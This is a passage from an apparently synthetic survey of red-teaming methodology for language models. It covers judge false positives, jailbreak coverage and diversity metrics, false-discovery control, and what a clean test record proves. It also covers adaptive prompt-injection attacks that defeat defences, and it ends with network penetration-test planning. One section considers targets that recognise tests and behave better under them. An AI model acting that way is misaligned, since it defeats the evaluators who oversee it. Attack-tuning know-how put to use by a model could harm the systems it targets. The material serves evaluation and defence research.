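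Reporting only the highest of many scores also makes a false positive more likely, even if the tester learns nothing during the search. With a false-positive rate of 2% per reply, the chance of at least one false positive in 96 independent replies is 1 − 0.98⁹⁶ = 0.86. *Value Probes* reported the highest score from beam searches that each produced 96 replies. Some of those replies share part of a conversation and so aren't independent, which means the 0.86 figure doesn't apply to them exactly.

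*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examined both effects with human labels for 6,642 replies that an automated judge had flagged as harmful. The replies came from five attack methods and four open models. The human labelers agreed with the judge in only 1,437 cases, or 22%, according to the paper's counts. The paper appears to swap the percentages for harmful and harmless replies, but it also reports fewer replies at higher human harm ratings, which fits the counts.

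The audit provides good evidence that long searches collect false positives. Best-of-N, an attack that sends up to 10,000 slightly altered copies of each request, had the highest success rate in one comparison. When the team multiplied each attack's rate by the judge's precision (the share of flagged replies that people also considered harmful), Best-of-N ranked last.

There is less evidence that testers learned to exploit the judge. One attack, GCG-REINFORCE, uses a judge's scores to choose its next step, so if it had learned to exploit the judge, the scores should have risen during the search while the human ratings stayed flat. Neither the scores nor the ratings rose consistently across the attacks that the team tracked. The paper also lists PAIR among the attacks that don't use a judge's feedback, even though PAIR's tester reads the judge's score after every failed attempt.

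The paper's title refers to a further test, in which four other judges agreed with the human labels only slightly more often than a coin toss would. This result applies only to replies that the first judge had flagged. That sample left out most plain refusals, which are the easiest to judge, so the four judges would probably have done much better on everything the targets wrote. The result is still worrying for red-teaming, because reported successes come from the flagged replies.

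### Checking the reported successes

A simple precaution is to use one judge to guide the search and a different one to score the final result. Metis instead used the same evaluator to advise the tester and to decide when an attack had succeeded. But a separate judge helps only if it makes different mistakes. Generation Exploitation used separate classifiers to select and to judge replies, but trained both in the same way on similar data, so the two classifiers probably shared many errors.

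Adding more judges has the same limitation. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the judges were sometimes almost unanimous and still wrong. One judge's accuracy fell from 54% to 17% on replies that every other judge had got wrong. If the judges' errors had been independent, its accuracy would have stayed about the same.

People therefore need to read at least some of the replies, which is easier for a small search. A tester that stops at the first success on each of 100 goals produces at most 100 replies flagged as successes, and one person could read them all in a day. Reading the flagged replies reveals false positives, but people also need to read a sample of the unflagged replies to find missed successes.

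*Logic Hijacking of RAG* (2026), which tests whether a planted document can make an assistant accept a false claim, includes such a check. People reviewed 150 randomly chosen verdicts and found 98% of them correct. With three errors in that sample, the judge's true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4% to 5.7%. The error count also combines false positives and false negatives, which have opposite effects on the measured success rate. When the team ran the judge again on a sample of replies, it repeated 99.1% of its verdicts, which shows that it is consistent but not that its verdicts are correct.

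This judge probably did so well because it only had to decide whether the assistant had accepted one particular claim. That is easier than judging harmful content, where the judge has to decide how much help is too much, and people can disagree about that too. *A Coin Flip for Safety* checked 90 of its hired labellers' decisions and agreed with 95% of them.

If a person rejects the winning reply, the search may have stopped too early. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged replies for each goal. If 30% of flagged replies are real successes and the judge's errors are independent, one flagged reply gives a 30% chance of a real success, and five give an 83% chance of at least one. The benefit is smaller in practice, because a judge that misunderstands one reply to a request is likely to misunderstand similar ones.

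Even a real success may be due to luck. If a message works 10% of the time and happens to work on its first use, the tester can't distinguish it from one that always works without sending it again. The new replies should be counted separately from the first, because the tester chose the message for its first result. The whole search also needs repeating, since a different random start may achieve different goals.

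### Counting different failures

A search with 100 successes may have found 100 weaknesses or only one. The simplest correction is to compare the wording of the messages and remove near-copies. A program can also cluster messages by meaning and count each cluster as a topic. Neither method gives the number of weaknesses. If a target complies with anyone who claims to be a doctor, that single weakness can produce successes on dozens of topics, and one repair might prevent them all.

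Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak-Zero*, count both wordings and topics. Their tester doesn't work through a list of goals. It receives 14 safety policies, each describing a category of harmful content such as hate speech, and tries to make the target violate each one in any way it can. They define three measures:

- Coverage is the share of policies for which the tester finds enough distinct successful messages, set at more than 1,000 out of 10,000. Two messages are distinct if their overlap in pairs of neighbouring words is below one third.
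- Diversity is the average number of topics among 1,000 successful messages for a policy.
- Fidelity is how closely the messages resemble those of real users. The team trained a small language model on real messages and measured its perplexity, which is higher for text the model finds harder to predict. Fidelity is the perplexity of real messages divided by that of the tester's messages, so higher is more realistic.

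In the main experiment, the open model Gemma 3 27B wrote 20,000 messages per policy, and Llama 3.1 8B replied to each message five times. A message counted as successful only if the judge, Llama Guard 3, flagged all five replies. The team then trained the tester on its own results, using different selections of examples.

| Version of the tester | Policies covered, of 14 | Average success rate | Topics | Fidelity |
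|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 9 | 21.1% | 196 | 0.475 |
| Trained on successful messages | 13 | 56.2% | 182 | 0.433 |
| Same, but with similar examples removed | 12 | 52.5% | 346 | 0.436 |
| Trained on successful messages and to prefer realistic ones | 12 | 50.9% | 169 | 0.553 |
| Both changes | 12 | 48.4% | 321 | 0.506 |

Training on successful messages alone more than doubled the success rate but made the messages less varied and less realistic. Removing similar examples from the training data raised the number of topics from 182 to 346 and lowered the success rate by less than four points. A researcher who looked only at success rates would have chosen the version with fewer topics.

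Hu and colleagues suggest prioritizing coverage when looking for new risks, diversity when collecting examples to retrain the target, and fidelity when estimating how often a product will misbehave in normal use. Fidelity alone can't provide that estimate, because a message can sound natural even if hardly any users would send it.

Llama Guard 3 selected the training examples and also scored the trained tester, so part of the improvement may come from learning that judge's mistakes. Requiring five flagged replies removes almost all random errors, since five false positives at 2% each would occur together about three times in a billion. It doesn't rule out learned mistakes, because if the judge misclassifies a certain kind of reply, it may flag all five. The rule also rejects many useful messages. A message that works 80% of the time would fail it 67% of the time.

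The best-known results come from a separate test on the HarmBench list, where Hu and colleagues report Success@30 rates of 99.5% against GPT-4o and 96.0% against Claude 3.5, both now old models. For each goal, the tester wrote 1,000 messages, tried them all on two open models and sent the 30 best to the real target. GPT-4o judged the replies, including its own.

A tester with few queries would need to change the three measures. The main experiment required 1.4 million replies from the target, and a search with 20 queries can't find 1,000 successes. Such a tester could instead report how many policies it tried, how many queries each received and how many policies had at least one confirmed failure.

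### Deciding which patterns are real

Developers often want to know about patterns of failure as well as single failures. A tester that sees three failures on medical questions may report that the target is especially unreliable on medicine, when the target fails just as often on everything else. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls single examples failure cases and patterns failure modes. It presents DISCO, a program that selects which patterns to report and aims to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported patterns that are not real.

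DISCO works in six steps:

1. A language model proposes a pattern that is precise enough to test, or returns to one it has already started testing. One such pattern could be that a certain type of message makes the target fail more than 5% of the time.
2. The program sends the target a batch of new messages that fit the pattern.
3. A statistical test gives a p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the pattern isn't real.
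4. The program turns the p-value into an e-value and multiplies the pattern's evidence score by it. The score starts at 1.
5. Testing of a pattern stops when its score reaches 50 or after three batches.
6. When the query budget runs out, the program ranks the patterns by score and calculates how many it can safely report.

The e-value is κ × p^(κ − 1), where κ is a number between 0 and 1 chosen in advance. If κ is 0.5, this equals 0.5 ÷ √p. Suppose three messages in a batch of five cause failures. If the true failure rate were 5%, three or more failures would occur with probability 0.0012, so the p-value is 0.0012 and the e-value is 14.7. If none of the five causes a failure, the p-value is 1 and the e-value is 0.5, which halves the score. When a pattern isn't real, the e-value averages at most 1, so a high score is unlikely to arise by luck.

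For the last step, let K be the number of patterns tested and α the highest acceptable false discovery rate. (This α is not the true success rate from the earlier formula.) The program reports the top k patterns, where k is the largest number that satisfies

k × (score of the kth pattern) ÷ K ≥ 1 ÷ α

Suppose K is 10, α is 10%, and the highest scores are 60, 55, 40 and 8. The program reports three patterns, because 3 × 40 ÷ 10 is 12, which is above 1/α (10), while 4 × 8 ÷ 10 is 3.2. An existing procedure, eBH, uses the same rule but requires an upper limit on the number of patterns in advance. With a limit of 40, the program would have reported none, since 3 × 40 ÷ 40 is 3. DISCO can use the actual number of patterns afterwards, with a small adjustment to α.

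In exchange for this flexibility, the standard version withholds the target's replies from the language model that picks the next pattern. The model receives only the earlier patterns, along with each one's batch count and rough score range. This is a serious drawback when queries are few, because the tester relies on the replies for ideas. Another version includes the replies but has a weaker guarantee. Both versions assume that each reply depends only on the current message, so the guarantee may fail if the target remembers earlier queries or becomes stricter after violations.

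Madras and colleagues tested DISCO on five harmless tasks, such as finding dishes for which a model writes longer recipes in French than in English. They compared it with methods that rely on a language model's judgment of which patterns are real, and gave every method the same number of queries. They then checked each reported pattern with 100 new queries. The table shows averages for the text tasks, with α set to 10% for the methods that use statistical tests.

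| Method | Patterns reported | Patterns confirmed | Estimated false discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the target about its own behaviour | 7.5 | 1.0 | 93% |
| Adaptive red-teaming by a language model | 7.5 | 3.1 | 45% |
| Investigator agent that keeps a research log | 7.5 | 4.0 | 27% |
| Investigator agent, filtered with eBH | 3.2 | 3.0 | 2% |
| Reporting any pattern whose score passes 10 | 8.4 | 7.9 | 1% |
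| DISCO | 7.4 | 7.1 | Below 1% |

The last two columns don't match exactly because the estimate allows for weak but real patterns that 100 queries can fail to confirm. Even so, the unfiltered methods reported many patterns that probably didn't exist. Filtering with eBH removed most of these but also some real ones. It reduced the number of confirmed patterns by 36%, averaged over all the methods and tasks.

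DISCO found far more real patterns than the filtered methods. A simple rule, reporting any pattern that scores above 10, did slightly better than DISCO on the text tasks but worse on the image tasks, with 5.9 confirmed patterns against DISCO's 6.9. The simple rule also exceeded the allowed false discovery rate in a simulation with known answers. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from testing each pattern on new queries, regardless of the rule used to choose which patterns to report.

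A tester with 20 queries can do a small version of this by searching with 15, choosing the most likely pattern and testing it with the other five. With α at 10% and only one pattern under test, the score has to reach 10, so three failures in five are enough. If messages of that type cause failures 80% of the time, the test has a 94% chance of confirming the pattern. If they cause failures 20% of the time, the chance is only 6%, even though 20% is four times the 5% used in the test.

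## What a search that finds nothing shows

When a search finds no failures, the target may be safe, or the tester may have looked in the wrong places or stopped too soon. The result is good evidence of safety only if the same search would probably have found a failure in an unsafe target.

### Zero failures in n trials

The simplest case is a test whose queries are independent random draws from one fixed set of messages. If a share p of draws produces a failure, the chance that n draws produce none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p for which this chance is 5%:

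p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up from 2.996. The exact bound is 13.9% after 20 clean replies and 0.57% after 520. If the true rate were above the bound, a clean record would occur less than 5% of the time. This doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below the bound, because that probability also depends on what the tester believed beforehand.

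The bound applies only to messages like those in the set, and it holds only if the judge catches every failure. If the judge missed one failure in five, the bound would be a quarter higher.

Even in a fixed test, prompts are often not independent, because many are paraphrases of a few templates and tend to succeed or fail together. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a preprint from the research group of the company APIsec, corrects for this with a standard method from survey sampling. If 520 prompts came in families of 25, with a correlation of 0.1 within each family, they would carry about as much information as 153 independent prompts, and the bound would be roughly 2%.

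The upper limit on an error rate also depends on what is counted as one case. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) checks how often an evaluation procedure accepts a signal that isn't there. It found no false acceptances among 20 components, which gives an upper limit of 13.9% on the false acceptance rate. Counting each component once per operating regime gives 54 clean cases and a limit of 5.4%, but the paper bases its safety claim on the 20 components.

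### Why an adaptive search breaks the rule

Software testers had to interpret searches that found nothing before red teams did. In fuzzing, a program feeds huge numbers of inputs to other software to try to make it crash. Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, asked what assurance a fuzzing campaign gives when it exposes no bugs. Many fuzzers learn from earlier inputs, so their chance of finding a particular error rises as they run. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, called this adaptive bias and developed estimators to deal with it.

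A red-team search with few queries can also find nothing because its queries are too alike. Suppose 30% of a tester's ideas would work on the target, and the tester spends 20 queries on variations of one idea. All 20 queries would then fail in 70% of searches. If the tester tried 20 independent ideas instead, all of them would fail in less than 0.1% of searches.

Kaur therefore counts a whole adaptive campaign as one trial, however many queries it contains. A second trial must start from scratch, with a different operator or random seed and no shared memory. At 95% confidence, the upper bound on the tester's chance of success is 95% after one failed campaign and 26% after ten. Ordinary users may encounter failures far more or less often than the tester does.

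Some adaptive tests do allow firm guarantees. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for a developer who already knows about some kinds of failure and wants to limit the chance that the next session will reveal a new kind. The method tests whether that chance is at least 10% by tracking the money of an imaginary gambler, who starts with one unit. In the simplest version, the money grows by 10% after each session without a new kind of failure and shrinks to a tenth after a session with one. If the chance is 10% or more, the odds don't favour the gambler, who has at most a 5% chance of ever holding 20 units. The developer can therefore stop testing whenever the money reaches 20 units.

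If no new kinds of failure appear, it takes 32 sessions to bring the bound on the chance of a new kind below 10%, compared with 29 for a test whose length the developer fixes in advance. One new kind of failure cancels the progress from about 24 clean sessions. The full method uses bets of different sizes and starting times. On records of real coding agents, it took 3,045 sessions on average to bring the bound below 10%, partly because the true chance began near 15% and fell slowly.

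The method also lets the developer test some tasks more often than others, but only if the developer knows the ratio of each task's chance of being chosen to its frequency in real use. A language model that invents its own attacks can't provide this ratio.

### How far a clean record shifts the odds

An upper bound doesn't measure how much a clean record should change anyone's mind. Kaur calculates this with a likelihood ratio, and the algebra is simple enough to check by hand. If an unsafe target fails at rate p₁ and an acceptable one at the lower rate p₀, the likelihood ratio after n clean, independent trials is

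Λ = [(1 − p₁) ÷ (1 − p₀)]ⁿ

This is the probability of the clean record on the unsafe target divided by its probability on the acceptable one. By Bayes' rule, multiplying the old odds that the target is unsafe by Λ gives the new odds. To bring Λ down to a chosen value τ, the tester needs

n ≥ ln τ ÷ ln[(1 − p₁) ÷ (1 − p₀)] ≈ −ln τ ÷ (p₁ − p₀)

Suppose a rate of 1% is unsafe and a rate of 0.5% is acceptable. The natural logarithm of 0.99 ÷ 0.995 is −0.005038, so halving the odds that the rate is 1% rather than 0.5% takes 0.6931 ÷ 0.005038 = 137.6 clean trials, which rounds up to 138. Cutting the odds to a tenth takes 458. The table gives the number of clean trials for three unsafe rates, each compared with half that rate, and for the 95% bound.

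| Result | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odds fall by a factor of 2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| 95% upper bound falls to the unsafe rate | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| Odds fall by a factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| Odds fall by a factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

At an unsafe rate of 0.1%, 520 clean trials give a likelihood ratio of only 0.77. Someone who started out 50% sure that the target was unsafe would still be 44% sure.

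How low the odds that a target is unsafe must be before release depends on how harmful a mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe target would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the odds start even, they have to fall by a factor of 100.

The number of trials required also depends heavily on which failure rates are compared. Kaur compares the unsafe rate with half that rate because safety reports often claim a reduction of that size. If the comparison were between a 1% failure rate and a target that never fails, only 69 trials without a failure would favor the second by a factor of two, and 230 would favor it by a factor of ten.

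Kaur also argues that, at an unsafe rate of 1%, a clean record on 520 prompts is stronger evidence than a single failure would be. Both results favour the safer hypothesis, because the unsafe target would fail about five times on average and the acceptable one about 2.6 times. With 520 prompts, a single failure counts against the target only if the unsafe rate is below about 0.27%. A single failure does prove that the target can fail, which no clean record can rule out.

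### From a small test to wide use

After 900 queries with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.33%, which would still allow about 300 failures in the next 90,000 queries. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to make a more precise forecast. They estimate each query's probability of causing a failure, take the ten highest and extrapolate the trend to a larger number of queries.

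In this trend, −ln(−ln p) rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries, where p is the highest failure probability expected among that many queries. Suppose the worst of 100 queries fails 0.01% of the time and the worst of 1,000 fails 0.1% of the time. Then −ln p falls by a quarter, from 9.21 to 6.91. If the trend continues, −ln p falls by another quarter with each tenfold increase in queries, so the worst of 10,000 will fail 0.56% of the time and the worst of 100,000 about 2.1%.

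The team tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using Claude models from 2024. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% were that close. But the average error was a factor of about 50, so some of the other forecasts must have been wrong by a factor of thousands.

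A tester with 20 queries and text-only access can't use this method. Most experiments used the model's output probabilities, and a version based on repeated sampling collected at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 queries. The forecasts also assume that future queries come from the same source as the test queries, so they don't cover an attacker who adapts.

With agents, the risk also depends on what happens after each failed attempt. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses a 2024 test of two Gemini 1.0 models on a task with four milestones. Each model made ten attempts at each milestone, starting from a prepared state, and failed all 40. From these results, the paper calculates how many attempts at single milestones an agent could make while we remain 97.5% confident that its chance of completing the whole task is at most 1%. The number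 is at least 169 if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but only ten if the agent keeps the milestones it has passed.

At that confidence level, the record can't rule out a success rate of 8.8% at every milestone. At that rate, the chance of four successes in a row is only about 0.006%, but an agent that keeps its progress doesn't need them in a row and can fail many times between successes. Both results assume that nothing in the agent's history makes it more likely to succeed than it was in the test. If one hidden cause decided every attempt, an agent with a 9% success rate at each of two milestones would reach both 9% of the time, compared with 0.8% if the attempts were independent.

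### Powerful testers and informative testers

The same likelihood ratio applies to a whole campaign. If a campaign succeeds with probability q₁ against an unsafe target and q₀ against an acceptable one, one failed campaign multiplies the odds that the target is unsafe by (1 − q₁) ÷ (1 − q₀).

If q₁ is 0.9 and q₀ is 0.1, this ratio is one ninth. Someone who was 50% sure that the target is unsafe would now be 10% sure. Kaur expresses the shift in bits as log₂ 9 = 3.17. This can exceed the one bit that a yes-or-no signal can supply on average because it describes a single result. At an unsafe rate of 0.1%, it would take about 4,400 clean replies to independent prompts to produce the same shift.

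A high attack success rate is not enough to make a tester's failures informative. If the tester succeeds 90% of the time against both kinds of target, the ratio is 1 and a failed campaign gives no information. If the success rates are 90% and 85%, a failed campaign gives 0.58 bits.

The formula depends on the ratio of the two chances of failure, not on the gap between q₁ and q₀, which Kaur describes as what matters. A tester that succeeds against 99% of unsafe targets and 90% of acceptable ones gives 3.32 bits of evidence when it fails, although the gap is only nine points. It rarely provides this evidence, because it fails against only one acceptable target in ten. If both kinds of target are equally common, one campaign by this tester gives 0.03 bits on average, compared with 0.53 for the tester with rates of 90% and 10%.

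PAIR's success rate was 88% against Vicuna and 4% against Llama-2. If a new target had to be as weak as Vicuna or as strong as Llama-2, one failed search on a typical goal would give three bits of evidence that it was as strong as Llama-2. But this calculation leaves out other attacks, which may work on a target that resists PAIR. Simply repeating a request worked for most of the requests that Chouldechova and colleagues sent to another Llama 2 model, though some of those requests were harmless.

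### Defences that pass fixed tests

A fixed list of known attacks can't respond to a new defence, so it may fail against many targets that an adaptive search would break. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences, most of them originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. The team set no tight limit on computing and none of the defences held, so the experiment gives no estimate of q₀ for these attacks or of what a search with 20 queries would have found.

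Later studies found that the gap between fixed and adaptive tests varied widely. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) compared defences for web agents. With SnapGuard, attacks compromised one type of agent 15.9% of the time in the fixed test and 80.6% in the adaptive one. With DeAction, the rates were 70.4% and 74.1%. Someone who relied on the fixed test to choose between the two would therefore pick the one that does worse against adaptive attackers.

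*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that, on a small open model, the average success rate of the best attack on each defence rose from 21.7% in a fixed test to 41.8% under adaptive attacks. Some defences with low rates in the fixed test reached 50%. The adaptive attacks ran on only 40 cases chosen for their vulnerability, which may explain part of the rise. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) reports that a guard that kept a fixed attack's success rate near zero failed in about a third of episodes against adaptive attacks. Both papers propose new defences, so their researchers had a reason to look for weaknesses in the old ones.

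Some defences hold up better. The defence in *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) stopped 94% of fixed attacks and 87% of adaptive ones, but the adaptive test used only 30 scenarios and a budget of ten. Two of the adaptive attack variants never succeeded. Even if the scenarios were independent, the 95% upper confidence bound on each variant's success rate would be 9.5%.

An adaptive search can also do worse than a fixed attack. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates prompt injections, starts from known attacks but has to report newly written text. Against some defences, it succeeded less often than a fixed attack, so a low success rate on this benchmark doesn't guarantee that a defence is robust. A tester can avoid this problem by also trying the known attacks.

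### Three reasons to discount a failed campaign

Testers rarely know q₁ and q₀. They can estimate q₁ on a model they know is unsafe, but estimating q₀ requires a model they know is acceptable, which is harder to find. Kaur suggests using an upper limit for q₀ when no good estimate exists. This understates the evidence from a campaign that finds nothing, which is safer than overstating it.

Repeated campaigns by one tester may also share a blind spot. With success rates of 90% against unsafe targets and 10% against safe ones, five independent failures would give 15.8 bits of evidence that a target is safe. But suppose the tester can never succeed against 5% of unsafe targets, because it lacks the right kind of attack, and succeeds often enough against the rest to keep its overall rate at 90%. Five failures then give only 3.6 bits, hardly more than one failure gives. A campaign by a second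 tester with different methods would add more evidence than another by the first.

The target may also behave better when it recognises a test. Suppose half of unsafe targets always recognise the tester and then act exactly like acceptable ones. One failed campaign would give 0.85 bits of evidence instead of 3.17, and no number of them could give more than one bit in total. More testing of the same kind can't rule out the targets that recognise the test. The tester would need queries that look like ordinary use, or access to the model's internals.

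### Calibration with planted weaknesses

Testers could measure both success rates on targets in which they have planted weaknesses. Laboratories already build models with known dangerous abilities, but Kaur notes that they almost never publish how often their tests detect those abilities.

A developer could make many copies of one open model and train half of them to have a weakness, such as approving wrong sums whenever the user claims to be an accountant. The other half would get the same amount of harmless training. A tester that doesn't know which copies are which would then attack all of them, with the same query budget, judge and filters as in the real test. Its success rate on the weakened copies estimates q₁, and its success rate on the others estimates q₀.

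A handful of copies is too few for a precise estimate. If the tester succeeds on nine of ten weakened copies and one of ten others, the best estimate is again 3.17 bits per failed campaign. But the 95% lower limit for q₁ is 0.61 and the upper limit for q₀ is 0.39, which together give only 0.62 bits. With 90 successes in 100 and 10 in 100, the same calculation from the limits gives about 2.35 bits.

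The planted weaknesses should differ in kind and in how often messages trigger them, and the developer should report results for each group separately. A random search with 20 queries has an 18% chance of hitting a weakness that one message in a hundred triggers, so a good average could hide very poor detection of rare failures. The developer should also train some copies to behave well whenever a message looks like a test, to measure how much this lowers q₁.

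Planted weaknesses may be easier to find than those that arise by accident. If so, the estimate of q₁ would be too high, and a null result would seem more reassuring than it should. Developers could check for this by running the tester on older versions of a product whose weaknesses were discovered only after release, provided that the tester's model wasn't trained on descriptions of them.

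## How planning for network penetration tests differs

Programs were planning attacks on computer networks long before people began testing chatbots. In a penetration test, security professionals attack an organisation's computers with its permission, to find weaknesses before criminals do. *Learning Robust Penetration Testing Policies under Partial Observability* (Simon, Libin and Mees, 2025) divides the work into five phases: finding the machines and the services they run, scanning for weaknesses, breaking in, gaining higher privileges and reporting the findings. The tester sees only part of the network, and every action takes time and may alert the defenders. This is much like red-teaming with few queries, except that a network tester can usually rely on a fact after learning it. Most planners for networks depend on that.

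### Attack graphs and shortest paths

An attack graph shows how attack steps can combine. Each step has preconditions, which must be true before the attacker can take it, and postconditions, which become true if it works. For example, control of a web server may be a precondition for reaching the database behind it. Hoffmann (2015), in *Simulated Penetration Testing*, traces these graphs to the late 1990s and notes that researchers use the term loosely, sometimes for the list of possible steps and sometimes for every situation the steps could lead to.

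Many attack graphs are monotonic, meaning that the attacker never loses anything already gained, such as a password or control of a machine. This assumption greatly reduces the computation needed. Fifty facts that can each be true or false allow about 10¹⁵ combinations. But if facts can only become true, a program can start with what the attacker has, add everything the attacker can gain from it, and repeat, finishing within 50 rounds.

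In 2010, the security company Core Security began using classical planning in a commercial product. A classical planner starts from a completely known situation and searches for a sequence of actions, each with a guaranteed outcome, that reaches a goal. In Core Security's model, each action is a known attack on one software configuration. To use it, the attacker must control one machine that is connected to a second machine with that configuration. The attack then gives control of the second machine.

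The product scans the network before planning and assumes that each machine has the configuration that seems most plausible. It combines an attack's past success rate and running time into a single penalty, which is higher for unreliable attacks, rather than treating the success rate as a probability.

If the goal is to control one particular machine, the planner only has to find the easiest route to it on a map of the network. Suppose breaking into a web server takes 10 units of effort, and attacking the database directly from there takes another 20. Going from the web server to the database through an office computer takes two steps of 5 units each, so the attacker should take this detour, for a total of 20 units instead of 30. Route-finding programs solve such problems quickly, even on large maps.

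Hoffmann argues that planning mainly benefits security staff by showing them where the most serious weaknesses are, and his analysis assumes that nobody carries out the plan. He also warns that a network may be unsafe even when the planner finds no attack, because the model leaves out much of the real system.

### Scanning only when it helps

Scanning every machine first takes time and generates network traffic, and still leaves some doubt about what each machine runs. *Penetration Testing == POMDP Solving?* (Sarraute, Buffet and Hoffmann, 2013) therefore models the test as a POMDP, in which the planner decides when a scan is worth the time and traffic. In this model, a machine's configuration is hidden but fully determines whether an attack works, so repeating an attack on an unchanged machine achieves nothing.

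In one of their examples, a machine has one of eight equally likely configurations, and a given attack works on only one of them. A scan showing that the machine runs the operating system the attack needs rules out four configurations, which raises the attack's chance of success from 1/8 to 1/4. A second scan, of the relevant port (a numbered entry point for network traffic), raises the chance to 1/3 if the port is open and lowers it to zero if it is closed. Each result rules out the configurations that don't fit it, whereas a chatbot's refusal usually only makes some explanations more likely and others less so.

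A failed attack can be as informative as a scan. *POMDPs Make Better Hackers* (Sarraute, Buffet and Hoffmann, 2013) describes two attacks that both fail if a machine has a certain protection switched on. Success earns a reward of 100, and each attempt subtracts 10. At one point in the test, the second attack has a 20% chance of success, so its expected value is 100 × 0.2 − 10 = 10. If the first attack has already failed, the protection is probably on, so the second attack's chance of success is only 5%. Its expected value is then −5, and the tester should give up.

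The starting probabilities come from the previous test, perhaps a month ago, which the model assumes gave the tester perfect knowledge of every machine. The model then uses the estimated daily chance of each software update to calculate what the machines probably run today. In the example, the protection was off at the last test, but after 30 days there is a more than 70% chance that it is on. Sarraute and colleagues call this model of updates reasonable but not realistic.

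### Splitting the network by machine

An exact POMDP for a whole network quickly becomes too large, because it has to cover every combination of configurations. If each machine can be in 19 conditions, as in the example with two attacks, six machines have about 47 million combinations. Sarraute and colleagues therefore split the planning into four levels:

1. Divide the network into groups of subnetworks, arranged so that an attacker has to pass through one particular subnetwork to get from one group to the next.
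2. Within each group, find the best path to every subnetwork that is worth reaching.
3. Within each subnetwork, choose which machine to attack first.
4. Solve a separate POMDP for each machine.

The program works backwards from the far end of the network. It adds the value of whatever lies behind a machine to the machine's own value, so a machine that holds nothing worth stealing can still be a valuable target if it leads to one that does. The plan can fall short of the best one because the program commits to attacking one machine first in each subnetwork, when trying one promising attack on every machine there might work better.

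On networks small enough for the full POMDP, splitting the problem lowered the quality of the plan by 1.96% on average and 14.1% at worst. With one machine, the split version scored 1.14% better, which is probably simulation noise because the problem is then the same for both versions. The average loss grew with the number of machines and reached 4.37% at six. Hoffmann later wrote that models with more than one machine had been infeasible, but the full POMDP could handle a few machines in these comparisons.

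Sarraute and colleagues' results show that the split version is a good substitute for the full POMDP on small networks. With about 100 machines and 100 attacks, the split version always finished in under 37 seconds, but the full POMDP can't be solved in practice at that size, so nobody knows how much worse the split version's plans are. Sarraute and colleagues had also not yet compared their method with Core Security's approach of scanning everything first, so it is unclear how much a company would gain by replacing its classical planner.

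### Hoffmann's map of the models

Hoffmann arranges the possible models by how they treat uncertainty and by how attack steps affect one another.

| Uncertainty | Each step leads from one machine to another | Steps can have several preconditions, and gains are permanent | Steps can also undo earlier gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Shortest path, as in Core Security's model | Many attack graphs | General classical planning |
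| Attacks succeed with fixed probabilities | The "Canadian Hacker Problem" | Markov decision process with permanent gains | General Markov decision process |
| Configurations are hidden | The same problem with partial observation | POMDP with permanent gains | General POMDP, including the one that Sarraute and colleagues split by machine |

Hoffmann named the Canadian Hacker Problem after an older puzzle, in which a traveller discovers along the way that some roads are blocked. The hacker's problem is easier because the hacker keeps control of every captured machine, and so never has to travel back from a blocked route.

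The models in the middle row are attractive because security companies already collect success rates. But a planner with fixed probabilities doesn't update them when an attack fails. If an attack has a 30% chance of success, the model gives ten repeats a 97% chance of at least one success. On a real machine with the wrong software, all ten would fail. Hoffmann's remedy is to allow each attack only once per machine, but the model still treats two attacks that depend on the same setting as independent.

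He also suggests giving the simulated attacker a budget and maximising the chance of reaching the goal within that budget. A red team with a fixed number of queries has the same aim.

Contingent planning is another compromise. A contingent plan is a tree of instructions, such as "scan this machine, attack it if the port is open, and otherwise move to the next one". The planner needs a list of possible configurations but not necessarily their probabilities, which are hard to estimate. Without probabilities, though, it may prepare as carefully for a remote possibility as for a likely one. *POMDP + Information-Decay* (Schwartz, Kurniawati and El-Mahassni, 2020) cites a 2018 model of this type by Shmaryahu and others among the simpler approaches that scale better than POMDPs, but notes that these approaches still assume fixed configurations and no defender.

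### Beliefs that decay

Hoffmann left the defender out partly to keep the models simple, and partly because he thought an attack was basically over once the defender noticed it. Schwartz and colleagues instead consider a defender who keeps repairing the network during the attack. Modelling both sides fully would produce a two-player game with incomplete information, which is harder to solve than a POMDP, so they reduce the defender to a single number, the decay factor d. This is the probability, at each time step, that the defender changes any given network property that the attacker's current action doesn't involve.

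Suppose an attacker has just confirmed that a port is open, and d is 0.1. Without another scan, the probability that the port is still open falls to 0.90 after one step, 0.66 after five and 0.55 after ten. Scanning the port again may then be worthwhile, which it never is on a network that doesn't change.

One version of the planner fixes d, and another learns it during the attack. The learning version adds the possible values of d to the hidden state, so the same updates track both the network and the defender. With ten possible values, the number of states for a single machine rises from 3,072 to 30,720.

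Against defenders who changed the network, both decay models clearly did better than a POMDP planner that ignored the defender. Schwartz and colleagues also tested a planner that knew one defender's strategy and could see that defender's next action. It did best against the defender it had planned for, but did worse than the decay models against a defender who acted at random.

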